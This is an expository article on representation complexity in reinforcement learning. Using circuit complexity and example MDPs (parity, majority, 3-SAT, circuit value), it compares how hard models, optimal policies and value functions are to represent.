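# Representation complexity in reinforcement learning and what it implies about rational agents

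## What does an agent have to represent, and how is its complexity measured?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how agents act over many steps and learn from rewards. Such an agent can keep what it knows in three forms. A model specifies where each action leads in the agent's world and what reward it brings. A policy gives an action for each situation. A value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from each situation onward. The representation complexity of any of these is the size or depth of the smallest device that computes it, usually a logical circuit or a neural network. The three can differ greatly in complexity for the same world.

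*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) was the first paper to measure the complexity of these functions using circuits, with the aim of finding a general measure. Earlier work had counted the linear pieces in a function's graph, which suits only some functions, whereas a circuit can compute any function that a computer stores. What an agent has to represent also matters outside engineering, because the usual account of a rational agent describes how well the agent does but not what it would have to contain.

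### A decision problem solved by hand

The standard setting is the finite-horizon Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a fixed number of steps, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

Suppose a workshop owner has three days left on a lease and one machine, which is either good or worn. Each morning the owner either runs the machine or repairs it. The model consists of three rules. Running a good machine earns 1 and leaves it good or worn with equal probability. Running a worn machine earns 0.4 and leaves it worn. Repairing the machine earns nothing and leaves it good the next morning.

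The owner can find the best plan by working backwards. Day 3 is the last day, so running the machine is better in either state. On day 2, running a worn machine brings 0.4 that day and 0.4 the next, a total of 0.8. Repairing it brings nothing that day and 1 the next, so repairing is better. Running a good machine on day 2 brings 1 that day and an even chance of 1 or 0.4 the next, for an expected total of 1.7. The owner can then use the day 2 totals to work out day 1 in the same way.

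| Day | Good, run | Good, repair | Worn, run | Worn, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.35 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The numbers in the table are the optimal Q-function, written Q*: the expected total reward from taking a given action now and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal value function V* keeps only the better of the two actions, so V* for a worn machine on day 1 is 1.7. The backward calculation is the Bellman equation, which for day t reads

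Qₜ*(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Qₜ₊₁*(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, P is the transition probability, the sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. After the last day, the future term is zero.

The best policy fits in one sentence: repair a worn machine unless it is the last day, and otherwise run it. Four owners can all act this way while storing different information. An owner who has the policy can follow it. An owner who has Q* compares two numbers and takes the action with the larger one. An owner who has V* also needs the model to see which state each action leads to. An owner who has only the model has to redo the backward calculation before acting.

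A rational agent, in the standard sense, maximises expected total reward. In an MDP this means that its policy attains V* from every state, and such a policy always exists. Starting from a good machine, the rational owner expects 2.35. An owner who never repairs anything expects 2.25, and the shortfall of 0.10 is that owner's regret. The definition picks the best of all possible functions from states to actions, regardless of how large a brain, program or rulebook that function would need. Ignoring size is harmless for a workshop with one machine. Bounded optimality is one way to take size into account, because it considers only the programs that a given computer can run and picks the best of those.

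### Why size matters

If the owner has twenty machines and one repairer, and each machine is either good or worn, the workshop has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, states. Each morning the owner can run everything or send the repairer to one machine, so there are 21 actions and about 22 million entries of Q* for each day. A computer can still hold that many, but every further yes/no feature doubles the number of states. Forty features give about 1.1 trillion states, and a hundred give about 10³⁰. A learner that fills in the table from experience would also have to visit every row, and it will never see most of them.

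So the table must be replaced by a compact function that computes each entry when the agent needs it. The model of the larger workshop is already compact. If the machines wear independently, it is twenty copies of the rules for a single machine, plus a line about which one the repairer visits. It is much less obvious that Q* has such a short description, because the machines share one repairer and their futures therefore depend on one another.

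In practice the learner searches a fixed class of candidate functions, such as all neural networks of a certain shape. Zhu and colleagues distinguish three sources of error. The search may fail to find the best candidate (optimisation error), there may be too little data to identify it (statistical error), or the class may contain nothing close to the true function (approximation error). Representation complexity concerns approximation error, which theorists have tended to assume is negligible while working mostly on the other two.

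### Four costs that are easy to confuse

An agent needs time to compute its actions as well as memory to store its representation. A chess program that stores only the rules needs very little memory but must do an enormous amount of computation before each move, while a complete table of best moves would need enormous storage but only a lookup for each move.

An agent may also need to remember its past. In an MDP, the current state and the day contain everything relevant, so the agent needs no memory of earlier steps. But if a cover hid the machine's wear and the takings arrived only when the lease ended, the owner would have to remember something, such as the number of days since the last repair. In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) point out that in such partially observed worlds the best policy and its values may depend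 on the full history, while the rules stay as simple as before. They expect the gap in complexity between the model and the policy and values to be wider there.

The last measure is sample complexity, the amount of experience an agent needs before its policy is nearly optimal. A small policy can take a lot of experience to learn. For example, if a lock opens to only one 20-bit code, the policy that opens it is twenty bits long and takes almost no time to run, but an agent that can only try codes one by one will need about half a million attempts on average.

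A fifth, closely related quantity is the work needed to solve an MDP. An older literature, going back to Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis in 1987, studies how hard it is to find the optimal decision. Feng and Zhong distinguish this from their own question, which is how complex the resulting function is, regardless of how much work it took to find.

### Circuits

A Boolean circuit maps input bits to output bits through a network of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops. Its size is the number of nodes, and its depth is the length of the longest path through it. Depth corresponds to computation time when all the gates work in parallel. Since computers encode states, actions and rewards as strings of bits, a circuit can represent a policy, which maps a state to an action; a value function, which maps a state and action to a number; or a deterministic model, which maps a state and action to the next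 state and reward.

Reducing a circuit's depth can greatly increase its size, as the parity function shows. Parity is 1 if the number of ones in the input is odd. For two bits, a circuit can compute it as "a or b, and not both", which takes four gates. For 20 bits, a circuit can pair off the bits, then pair off the results, until one remains. This takes 19 copies of the two-bit circuit, arranged in five layers, for a total of 76 gates. If the circuit must instead be a single OR of many ANDs, each AND gate has to check all 20 bits, because flipping a bit it ignored would change the parity but not the gate's output. Each AND gate therefore recognises exactly one input, and the circuit needs one for each of the 524,288 inputs with odd parity.

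Counting circuits also shows how a function's circuit size relates to the data needed to learn it. There are at most about 2¹⁵⁴⁰ circuits with 20 inputs and 100 two-input gates, so a learner who knows that one of them computes the target function has roughly 1,500 bits left to find out. For an arbitrary yes/no function of 20 bits, the learner has to find out 1,048,576 bits, one for each row of the truth table. As a rule of thumb, the data a learner needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is why Zhu and colleagues expect simple functions to need less data. The rule assumes that the learner's experience is informative, and the lock with its 20-bit code shows that this assumption can fail.

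### The classes

Any single function on 20 bits has a circuit of some fixed size, so complexity is measured by how circuit size grows with the number of input bits, n. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a function on inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one per length. The family is uniform if one simple program can print the right circuit for any n. In a non-uniform family, the circuit for 21 bits may have nothing in common with the circuit for 20, and there may be no method for finding either.

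AC0 is the class of functions computed by circuits of constant depth and size polynomial in the number of input bits, with gates that may take any number of inputs. Testing whether the present state is the goal state is in AC0, since one layer can compare all the bits and a single AND gate can combine the results. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that parity is not in AC0. Their proof fixes most of the input bits at random. A single 0 determines the output of an AND gate, and a single 1 that of an OR gate, so a small, shallow circuit tends to simplify until it hardly depends on the remaining bits, whereas parity still depends on all of them.

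Håstad later quantified this, showing in the 1980s that a depth-d circuit for parity on n bits needs size exponential in n^(1/(d−1)). According to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026), Lecomte and Ramakrishnan have built circuits of that order of size for every function that depends only on the number of ones in the input. A depth-three circuit for parity on 10,000 bits therefore needs size 2 to a power on the order of 100.

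TC0 extends AC0 with majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. The majority function is therefore in TC0, but like parity it is outside AC0. TC0 circuits can also compute parity. Adding constant inputs to a majority gate turns it into a test for "at least k ones". The input has exactly k ones if the test for k succeeds and the test for k + 1 fails, so the circuit checks this for every odd k and takes the OR of the results. Its depth stays constant and its size grows in proportion to n.

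TC0 matters here because it contains everything computed by the neural networks that Feng and Zhong consider, which have a fixed number of layers, a polynomial number of units, and numbers stored to a precision of about log n bits. Real systems match this description only loosely, since designers add layers as their models grow, but theorists usually use TC0 to represent them.

P contains the problems that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time. A representative problem is circuit evaluation, which means finding a circuit's output from its wiring and inputs. A program can do this simply by evaluating the gates in order, but that takes many sequential steps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) defines a problem as P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P can be reduced to it with very little computation. Circuit evaluation is P-complete, so if constant-depth circuits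 with majority gates could do it, they could solve every problem in P.

NP contains the problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. The classic example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has three terms, as in "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Even an AC0 circuit can check a proposed assignment, but deciding whether a satisfying assignment exists is NP-complete.

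P/poly contains every problem that polynomial-size circuits of any depth can solve, whether or not the circuits are uniform. It includes all of P, along with some problems that no program can decide. For example, let the answer to every input of length n be "yes" if the nth computer program eventually halts, and "no" otherwise. This problem is undecidable, but it is in P/poly because the answer is the same for all inputs of a given length, so a circuit that outputs one fixed bit is correct for that length. Complexity theorists long treated such cases as a technicality. Lance Fortnow argues in *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025) that machine learning has changed this, because the weights produced by a long training run are in effect a useful non-uniform circuit that no short program can produce on demand.

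### What theorists have proved and what they conjecture

The classes form a chain, AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ P ⊆ NP. The first inclusion is strict because parity and majority are in TC0 but not in AC0. Nobody has proved that either of the other two inclusions is strict. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that TC0 differs from P, that P differs from NP, and that 3-SAT lies outside P/poly, but these are conjectures, so any theorem that relies on them is conditional.

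The lower bounds on circuit size that have been proved are much weaker than those believed to hold. The counting argument above shows that almost all functions of 20 inputs need more than 20,000 gates, because there are 2¹'⁰⁴⁸'⁵⁷⁶ such functions and at most about 2⁶⁰³'³⁰⁰ circuits of that size. Proving that a particular function is hard is more difficult. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) reports that the best lower bounds for explicit functions in general circuits were still linear in n. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, an OpenAI model proved the first faster-growing bound in November 2026, showing that deciding whether a list contains duplicates takes at least n(log n)ᵃ gates for some positive constant a. This is still far below a bound that exceeds every polynomial.

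Two other results from that autumn are easy to confuse with a resolution of P versus NP. In October an OpenAI model found an algorithm for 3-SAT. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, describes its running time as scaling roughly like exp(n/√log n). This refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so "NP-complete" no longer suggests fully exponential time. The new running time still grows faster than every polynomial. In November OpenAI and Anthropic separately proved VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for arithmetic with polynomials. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) makes clear that this does not settle P versus NP either.

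Whether a claim about what an agent can represent needs unproven assumptions therefore depends on the gates allowed. A proof that some value function has no small constant-depth circuit can be unconditional if the gates are AND, OR and NOT. If majority gates are also allowed, which brings in neural networks, a comparable claim about a P-complete or NP-complete value function needs a conjecture. With that proviso, the workshop's puzzle becomes the mathematical question of whether the model, the policy or the value function is the simplest to represent. Zhu and colleagues posed it for the model and the value function, and Feng and Zhong added the policy.

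## Can a world with simple rules have complicated values?

A world with simple rules can have complicated values, even if it has only two actions and its state is a single number. Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed such a world. Its rules can be drawn with a few straight lines, but its optimal policy and Q* need exponentially many. They credit Koller and Parr with observing in 1999 that a world with a compact variable-by-variable description can have a value function without one, but theirs was the first such result for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues later built two more worlds, measuring complexity by circuit size instead of network size. The complexity has a similar source in all three worlds, because a value depends on what happens many steps ahead, and applying a simple rule many times can have complicated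 effects.

How much these results imply for agents depends on the measure of complexity. Each of the three worlds becomes easy to represent with a different encoding of the state or a different set of gates.

### A world that shifts digits

In the world of Dong and colleagues the state s is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and the actions are 0 and 1. The world never ends, so they discount the future: a reward h steps away counts γʰ times its face value, for some γ below 1. Rewards much further off than H = 1/(1 − γ) steps hardly matter, and H serves as the horizon. The rules are

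f(s, 0) = 2s mod 1

f(s, 1) = 2s + 2^(−H) mod 1

r(s, 0) = 1 if s ≥ 1/2, and 0 otherwise

r(s, 1) = r(s, 0) − 2(γ^(H−1) − γ^H)

where "mod 1" drops the whole-number part. A graph of the next state against s consists of two straight segments for action 0 and three for action 1.

The rules are easier to follow in binary. Doubling s moves every digit one place to the left, and "mod 1" discards the digit that crosses the point. The reward is the first digit after the point, so an agent that always takes action 0 receives the digits of its starting state as rewards, one per step. Action 1 makes the same shift but also adds 1 in the Hth place and slightly reduces the reward.

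When H = 4, γ is 3/4 and the penalty for action 1 is about 0.21. From s = 0.10110 in binary (0.6875 in decimal), action 0 leads to 0.0110 and action 1 leads to 0.0111. The extra 1 becomes the first digit after the point four steps from now, which adds a discounted reward of 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. This is more than the penalty, so the agent should take action 1.

From 0.10101, however, the shift alone leads to 0.0101, which already has a 1 in the fourth place. Adding another 1 there causes a carry and gives 0.0110. The number of 1s is the same, and one of them arrives a step sooner, but that is worth only about 0.11, half the charge. A longer carry would reduce the number of 1s and be worse still. So here the agent should take action 0.

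The same reasoning works for larger H. The optimal policy is to take action 1 if digit H + 1 of the state is 0, and action 0 if that digit is 1. As s increases, the digit changes every 2^(−(H+1)), and the optimal action changes with it, so the policy has 2^(H+1) pieces across the whole range. That is 2,048 pieces for H = 10 and more than two million for H = 20, while the dynamics have at most three in both cases.

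The optimal value function, with sᵢ for the ith digit, is

V*(s) = Σ γ^(i−1) sᵢ (for i ≤ H) + Σ [γ^(i−1) − 2(γ^(i−2) − γ^(i−1))(1 − sᵢ)] (for i > H)

The first sum covers the digits that the agent leaves as they are. In the second sum, every digit will be a 1 by the time it reaches the front, and the agent incurs a penalty for each digit it had to change. The graph of V* is a fractal with no slope at any point.

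### What a simpler policy would lose

This detail matters because, as Dong and colleagues prove, a much simpler policy cannot earn nearly as much. If the agent starts from a uniformly random state, any piecewise linear policy that earns at least 92% of the optimal expected reward must have at least on the order of exp(cH)/H pieces, where c is a positive constant that does not depend on H.

The proof divides the states into 2^H equal intervals. Digit H + 1 is 0 in the left half of each interval and 1 in the right half, so a policy that takes the same action throughout an interval is wrong on half of it. For large H, a mistake lowers the total discounted reward by about 0.37, the discounted value of the lost 1, except where a carry offsets most of the loss. Dong and colleagues therefore count only the half of the intervals in which a carry cannot offset the loss. The average loss in those intervals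 is at least 0.183 per step.

A policy with far fewer than 2^H pieces takes a single action on nearly all of these intervals. It cannot steer away from them, because the shift keeps spreading the states almost evenly over the whole range. The agent therefore spends nearly half its time in these intervals and loses about 0.183 × 0.49, or 0.09, per step. Since the best policy earns at most 1 per step, this loss brings the agent below 92% of the best policy's reward. The calculation assumes that H is above 500. At H = 501, it rules out every policy with fewer than 10¹⁴⁴ pieces.

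Dong and colleagues apply this to neural networks by counting the pieces a network can produce. They consider ReLU units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit can add one kink to the graph. With a single number as input, one hidden layer of d units gives at most d + 1 pieces, and L such layers give at most (d + 1)^L. If L is fixed and the width d is polynomial in H, the number of pieces is also polynomial in H, which is too few. The same limit applies to a network that stores a Q-function, because with two actions the resulting policy has at most twice as many pieces as the Q-function.

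Greater depth removes the obstacle, because a network with H layers can represent Q* by carrying out one step of the Bellman calculation in each layer. But Dong and colleagues found in experiments that such networks were hard to train, even in a toy world.

Dong and colleagues also give a version with five actions and no jumps in the dynamics, where a policy needs exponentially many pieces to earn 99% of the optimal reward. The complexity therefore doesn't depend on the jumps in the first version's rules, which send two neighbouring states on either side of 1/2 to opposite ends of the range.

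### Worlds drawn at random

A world designed to have a complicated policy is weak evidence about how common such worlds are, so Dong and colleagues also generated worlds at random. Each had a one-number state, two actions, a horizon of 10 steps and a reward equal to the state. They placed the corners of each rule at random and joined them with straight lines. Of 1,000 such worlds, 8.6% had an optimal policy with more than 100 pieces, even though the rules had at most four. When they made the rules zigzag by alternating high and low values at evenly spaced corners, 68.7% of the optimal policies had more than 1,000 pieces.

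The gap between simple rules and complicated values does not need fine tuning, but it was uncommon until the rules became steep. The zigzag rules have an average slope of about 2, much like the doubling rule, so they also stretch small differences between states into large ones.

Dong and colleagues then trained standard algorithms on one zigzag world whose optimal policy has 765 pieces and whose Q* has about 40,000. DQN, which trains a network to approximate Q*, did not come close to the optimal reward even with 16,384 hidden units and a million trajectories. SLBO and MBPO, which learn the rules and use them to train a policy network, also failed. Dong and colleagues' planner BOOTS, which looks ahead with a learned model, succeeded.

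Dong and colleagues' explanation for the failures, that the networks lacked capacity, can only be partly right. By their own count, one hidden layer of 16,384 units cannot produce 40,000 pieces, so DQN's network could not match Q* exactly. But a function that ranks the two actions correctly in every state needs only about 765 pieces, so the network had ample capacity for an optimal policy that training did not find.

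In more realistic environments, Dong and colleagues found no Q* that was too complicated for a large network. They tried several simulated robot tasks, including controlling a humanoid and turning a cube with a robot hand. With enough data, a model-free algorithm matched the best known performance on all of them.

Later measurements support this. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) counted the linear pieces in trained policies for four simulated bodies, using networks of 32 to 192 units. In the "half-cheetah" running task, which the paper treats as representative, the number of pieces along the final policy's path grew by only about 50% during training. The density of pieces depended mainly on the number of units and little on depth, even though the largest possible number of pieces grows exponentially with depth.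 These networks performed well with policies far less jagged than the shift world's. The optimal policies for these tasks are unknown, however, and could be more jagged than the ones that training found.

### Flipping bits in pairs

In Zhu and colleagues' parity MDP, the state is a string of n bits and the agent has n steps. At each step, the agent picks two positions and flips the bits there. Picking the same position twice changes nothing. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it begins in the all-zero state.

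Let n = 4. From 1010 the agent can flip bits 1 and 3, reach 0000 and stay there for the remaining three steps, so V*(1010) = 3. From 1011 it can never reach 0000, because flipping two bits changes the number of ones by two or leaves it the same. Three ones can become one but never zero, so V*(1011) = 0.

The model has a small circuit of constant depth. The reward is a single AND gate applied to the negated bits:

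r(s) = ¬s₁ ∧ ¬s₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬sₙ

If the action names positions i and j, the new value of bit k is

s′ₖ = sₖ ⊕ [i = k] ⊕ [j = k]

where ⊕ means "one or the other but not both" and a bracket is 1 if the equation in it is true. Each new bit depends on one old bit and on the two position numbers, which are only about log₂ n bits long. The circuit can compute all n new bits at the same time.

The value function has no such circuit. If the number of ones is even, the agent can remove two per step and reach the all-zero state with steps left over. If it is odd, the agent can never reach that state, so V* is positive exactly when the number of ones is even. Given a circuit for V*, an OR gate over its output bits would test whether the value is positive, and a NOT gate would turn the result into parity. A circuit of constant depth and polynomial size for V* would therefore give one for parity, which Furst,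 Saxe and Sipser proved impossible. The same argument applies to Q* for n above 2, with the action fixed to one that changes nothing.

Yet an agent can act optimally in this world without computing parity. It can flip the two leftmost ones and, if there are fewer than two, leave the state alone. When the number of ones is even, no route is faster. When it is odd, every policy earns nothing, so this one is still optimal. A small circuit of constant depth can find the two leftmost ones, because a bit is the leftmost one if it is 1 and every bit before it is 0, and the test for the second is similar. Choosing an action is therefore easier than telling whether the agent will ever earn anything.

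### A value that counts

The parity MDP is a single world for each n. Zhu and colleagues' main result concerns a family of worlds called majority MDPs. The state has n representation bits, which describe the situation, and b control bits, which hold the number of one representation bit, where n = 2^b − 1. There are two actions:

- Action 0 moves the control bits on to the next number in some fixed order, which starts at all zeros, goes through every number once and stays at all ones.
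- Action 1 flips the representation bit that the control bits point to and leaves the control bits alone. It does this only if the representation bits satisfy a condition C, and otherwise has the same effect as action 0.

The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step if, at the start of that step, the representation bits equal a target string and the control bits are all ones. It has 2^b + n steps. The condition stands for the rules that limit what an agent can do, such as the rules of chess or the law on advertising.

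Suppose b = 2 and n = 3, so there are seven steps. Let the control bits count upwards, let the target be 111, and let the condition always hold. The agent starts with control bits 00 and representation bits 010, so bits 1 and 3 are wrong. It moves the control bits to 01 and flips bit 1. Bit 2 is already right, so the agent moves the control bits through 10 to 11 and flips bit 3. The three moves and two flips take five steps, and the agent earns 1 in each of the remaining two.

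In general the agent needs 2^b − 1 moves plus one flip for every wrong bit. From a starting state with all control bits at zero, this leaves

V*(s) = n + 1 − (number of wrong bits)

Subtracting the value from n + 1 therefore gives the number of wrong bits as a b-digit binary number, whose leading digit is 1 exactly when more than half of the n bits are wrong. Subtraction is in AC0, so if V* were in AC0, the majority function would be too. Majority is not in AC0, so neither is V*.

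The model is in AC0, whatever order the control bits follow. A table of their successors has only 2^b = n + 1 rows, so a small circuit can encode any order. The rest of the transition only has to check whether the control bits point to a given representation bit and flip it if so. Zhu and colleagues' separation therefore holds for every target and every order, provided that action 1 always works.

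Zhu and colleagues extend the result to worlds with a random condition. The condition is an OR of short ANDs with m terms in total, where m is less than n/2, so it ignores at least half of the representation bits. If the target satisfies the condition, the agent can start with all the bits used in the condition already correct and flip the others freely. The value then counts the wrong bits among the others, and majority on about n/2 bits is still outside AC0. Each AND has a fixed chance of being true at the target, so the probability that the whole condition fails there shrinks exponentially with m. Zhu and colleagues also sketch a version in which a flip succeeds only half the time. More wrong bits still mean a lower expected reward, so the count can still be worked out from the value.

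Zhu and colleagues describe this as a broad class and suggest the gap is common. But only the condition is random, and every world in the class has the same pointer and the same kind of goal. They say it is an open question whether a randomly drawn MDP would show the gap with high probability.

### How the gap depends on the measure

The shift world supports Zhu and colleagues' objection to counting linear pieces. If the agent receives the state as separate binary digits, the optimal policy is the negation of digit H + 1, which takes one NOT gate however large H is. The model needs more gates because action 1 requires addition with carrying. The policy goes from being exponentially more complex than the dynamics to being simpler, although the world is the same. The policy was hard for a network of fixed depth because the network had to extract one distant digit from a state given as a single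 number.

The shift world's value function stays hard for AC0 even in binary. In the formula for V*, each of the first H digits has its own weight, and the weights of the first √H/2 digits are very close to 1. With all the other digits fixed, the weighted sum of these √H/2 digits, rounded to the nearest whole number, is the number of 1s among them. A small constant-depth circuit for V* could therefore compute majority on √H/2 bits, which is impossible for such a circuit.

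Circuit size has a similar weakness, because it depends on which gates are allowed. Feng and Zhong point out that the value function of a majority MDP is in TC0, since majority gates can count. A network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size can represent the model, the optimal policy and the optimal values. The values on the starting states don't even need a hidden layer, because V* is linear in the bits there. Each bit adds sᵢ to the count of wrong bits if its target is 0 and 1 − sᵢ if its target is 1. The formula for the shift world is also linear in its digits. Parity needs one hidden layer, which adds up the bits and applies a zigzag function with n pieces to the total.

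The table shows what fits in a device of fixed depth. "Small" means the size is polynomial in H or n, and "large" means no polynomial size is enough.

| World | Form of the state | Device | Model | Policy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | One real number | ReLU network | Small | Large | Large |
| Shift | Binary digits | AND, OR, NOT circuit | Small | One gate | Large |
| Parity | Bits | AND, OR, NOT circuit | Small | Small | Large |
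| Majority, no condition | Bits | AND, OR, NOT circuit | Small | Small | Large |
| All three | Bits | ReLU network | Small | Small | Small |

Some worlds have rules that small, constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute, but optimal values that such circuits cannot. Proving this requires no unproven assumption. The theorem of Dong and colleagues also holds for fixed-depth networks that receive the state as a real number, which is how a robot's controller usually receives a joint angle. But it relies on extreme precision. The proof assumes that H is above 500, while a standard 64-bit number holds only about 53 binary digits, so the digit that the policy needs is generally not stored once H is much above 52.

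A fixed-depth network can represent the optimal values in all of these constructions if it receives the state as bits, so the constructions do not show that optimal values are too complicated for ordinary networks. Acting well does not look difficult either. With the state in bits, an optimal agent reads one digit in the shift world, finds two ones in the parity MDP, and compares one bit with its target in the majority MDP without a condition. An agent with a small circuit could be perfectly rational in all three and still be unable to compute how much reward it will get.

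Dong and colleagues note that a model can also be far more complex than Q* if part of the state changes in a complicated way but never affects the reward. If the workshop had a screen showing an intricate pattern, a full model would have to predict the pattern, but the owner's Q* need not depend on it.

An ordinary network that receives the state as bits may still be unable to represent a world's values, but only if the world involves a harder problem than counting. Feng and Zhong use 3-SAT, and their result depends on the assumption that TC0 and NP differ.

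## Is a value function harder to represent than a policy, and a policy harder than a model?

Feng and Zhong argue that the model is usually the simplest to represent, followed by the optimal policy and then the optimal value function. Their 2024 NeurIPS paper supports this order with two kinds of world. In one, the rules are simple, but an agent has to solve a hard logic puzzle to act well. In the other, the rules and the best policy are both simple, but how much reward the agent will get is hard to work out. Both kinds involve problems harder than counting, so most theorists expect that fixed-depth neural networks can't solve them either.

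A short proof shows that the policy is never much harder to represent than Q*, provided there are not too many actions. There is no such proof that the model is never much harder to represent than the policy, and in some quite ordinary worlds the model is harder.

### A world built around a logic puzzle

A state of the 3-SAT MDP consists of a formula with n clauses over n variables, an assignment of 0 or 1 to each variable, and a counter. The agent chooses action 0 or 1 at each of n + 2 steps. At the start, the counter and all the variables are 0.

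The agent's first action decides whether it tries to satisfy the formula. If it takes action 0, it gets a reward of 0.5 on the last step, whatever it does in between. If it takes action 1, its next n actions become the values of the n variables, in order, and on the last step it gets a reward of 1 if these values satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise.

Take n = 3 and the formula

(u₁ ∨ u₂ ∨ u₃) ∧ (¬u₁ ∨ u₂ ∨ u₃) ∧ (¬u₂)

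where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The last clause can repeat its single term to make up the three that the format requires. Its job is to force u₂ to be 0. The first two clauses then force u₃ to be 1, because u₁ can satisfy only one of them. Two of the eight assignments work, 001 and 101, and the agent can reach the first of them like this:

| Step | Counter | Action | Assignment afterwards | Reward |
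|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 (try) | 000 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 000 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 000 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 001 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | either | 001 | 1 |

If we replace u₃ with u₂ in the first two clauses, the last clause still forces u₂ to be 0, but the first clause then requires u₁ to be 1 and the second requires it to be 0. No assignment satisfies all the clauses, so trying gives a reward of 0 and the agent should give up for a reward of 0.5.

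The model is in AC0. To compute the reward, a circuit looks up the value of every term at once, takes the OR of the three terms in each clause, takes the AND of the clauses and checks the counter. To compute the next state, it copies the formula, advances the counter and overwrites the one variable that the counter points to. As in the parity MDP, each new bit depends on only about log₂ n bits of the input, so a small circuit can compute all the new bits at once.

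The optimal policy is much harder to compute than the model. The best first action is 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so anything that computes this action for every formula solves 3-SAT. Computing Q* also solves 3-SAT, because the value of trying is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 otherwise. Both problems are in NP, because a satisfying assignment is a short proof that trying is best. Feng and Zhong conclude that computing the optimal policy and Q* are both NP-complete.

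The result depends on the formula being part of the state. If the designer of the world fixed one formula in advance, the best first action would be a constant. The result also applies only to policies that are optimal for every formula. An agent that always gives up needs no circuit and still earns at least half of the optimal reward on every formula.

Q* is hardest to represent in the early steps and easy to represent on the last, where it is just the reward. A few steps before the end, when only about log₂ n variables are left to set, there are about n ways to set them, and a constant-depth circuit can test them all at once. Feng and Zhong point out that optimal values are hard to represent because of the many steps still to come.

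### Any puzzle with checkable answers

Feng and Zhong use Turing machines to extend the construction to every NP-complete problem. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has finitely many internal states and reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. A nondeterministic machine has two possible moves at every step and accepts an input if some sequence of moves leads to its accepting state.

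In an NP MDP, the state consists of the machine's internal state, the contents of its tape, its position on the tape and a step counter. The agent chooses the machine's moves. As before, it can give up at the start for a reward of 0.5, or play on and earn 1 if the machine ends in its accepting state. In a packing problem, for example, the agent could choose which items go into a bag, and the machine would then add up their weights and values and check them against the limits.

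Each move of the machine changes one tape cell and the internal state, and shifts the head by at most one cell, so the model is in AC0 whatever the machine computes. But the policy and Q* are NP-complete whenever the machine solves an NP-complete problem.

This class is broad in that it contains a world for every NP-complete problem. But we can't infer from this how many of the worlds that agents meet in practice contain such a problem, or how often the hard instances would come up.

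### A world where acting is easy and predicting is hard

In the circuit value MDP, the policy is easier to represent than the value function. Each state holds a Boolean circuit with n nodes and a value for each node, which is 0, 1 or unknown. Some nodes are constants, and the rest are AND, OR or NOT gates. All values start as unknown. On each step, the agent picks a node, and its value becomes known if its inputs are known. The agent has n + 1 steps and earns a reward of 1 if the output node has the value 1.

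Consider a circuit with five nodes:

| Node | Type | Value | Value if node 2 is the constant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Constant 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Node 1 OR node 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | NOT node 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (output) | Node 3 AND node 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent can evaluate the nodes in order and have one step left to collect its reward. It earns 1 with the original circuit and 0 if node 2 is changed to the constant 1, but it takes the same five actions in both cases.

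The general policy is to evaluate the lowest-numbered node that is ready, meaning its inputs are known but its own value is not. Some node is always ready until the agent has evaluated them all, so n steps are enough. A constant-depth circuit can test every node for readiness at once and pick the first ready one, just as it can find the leftmost 1 in the parity MDP. The policy is therefore in AC0. The model is also in AC0, because each step looks up one gate and at most two inputs.

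The optimal value from the start is 1 if the circuit outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Computing this value requires evaluating the circuit, a P-complete problem. The agent can act perfectly by doing one small piece of the evaluation at a time, but a device that computes Q* has to finish the whole evaluation before the agent has done any of it.

The reward formula in Feng and Zhong's paper needs a correction. It gives a reward of 1 on every step that begins with the output node at 1, but their proof counts this reward only once. With repeated rewards, the agent should finish as early as possible and skip any node that does not feed into the output. To find those nodes, it would have to trace the wires back from the output. A designer could run two parallel wires through the circuit and let each bit of a string decide whether they cross, so that tracing them computes the parity of the string. The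 optimal policy would then lie outside AC0. Giving the reward only on the last step solves the problem, and the state can include a counter to identify that step, as in the 3-SAT MDP.

Feng and Zhong also generalise this world. In a P MDP, the state also holds an input string, and the circuit solves a given P-complete problem. The model and the policy are still in AC0, but computing Q* is P-complete.

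### From circuits to neural networks

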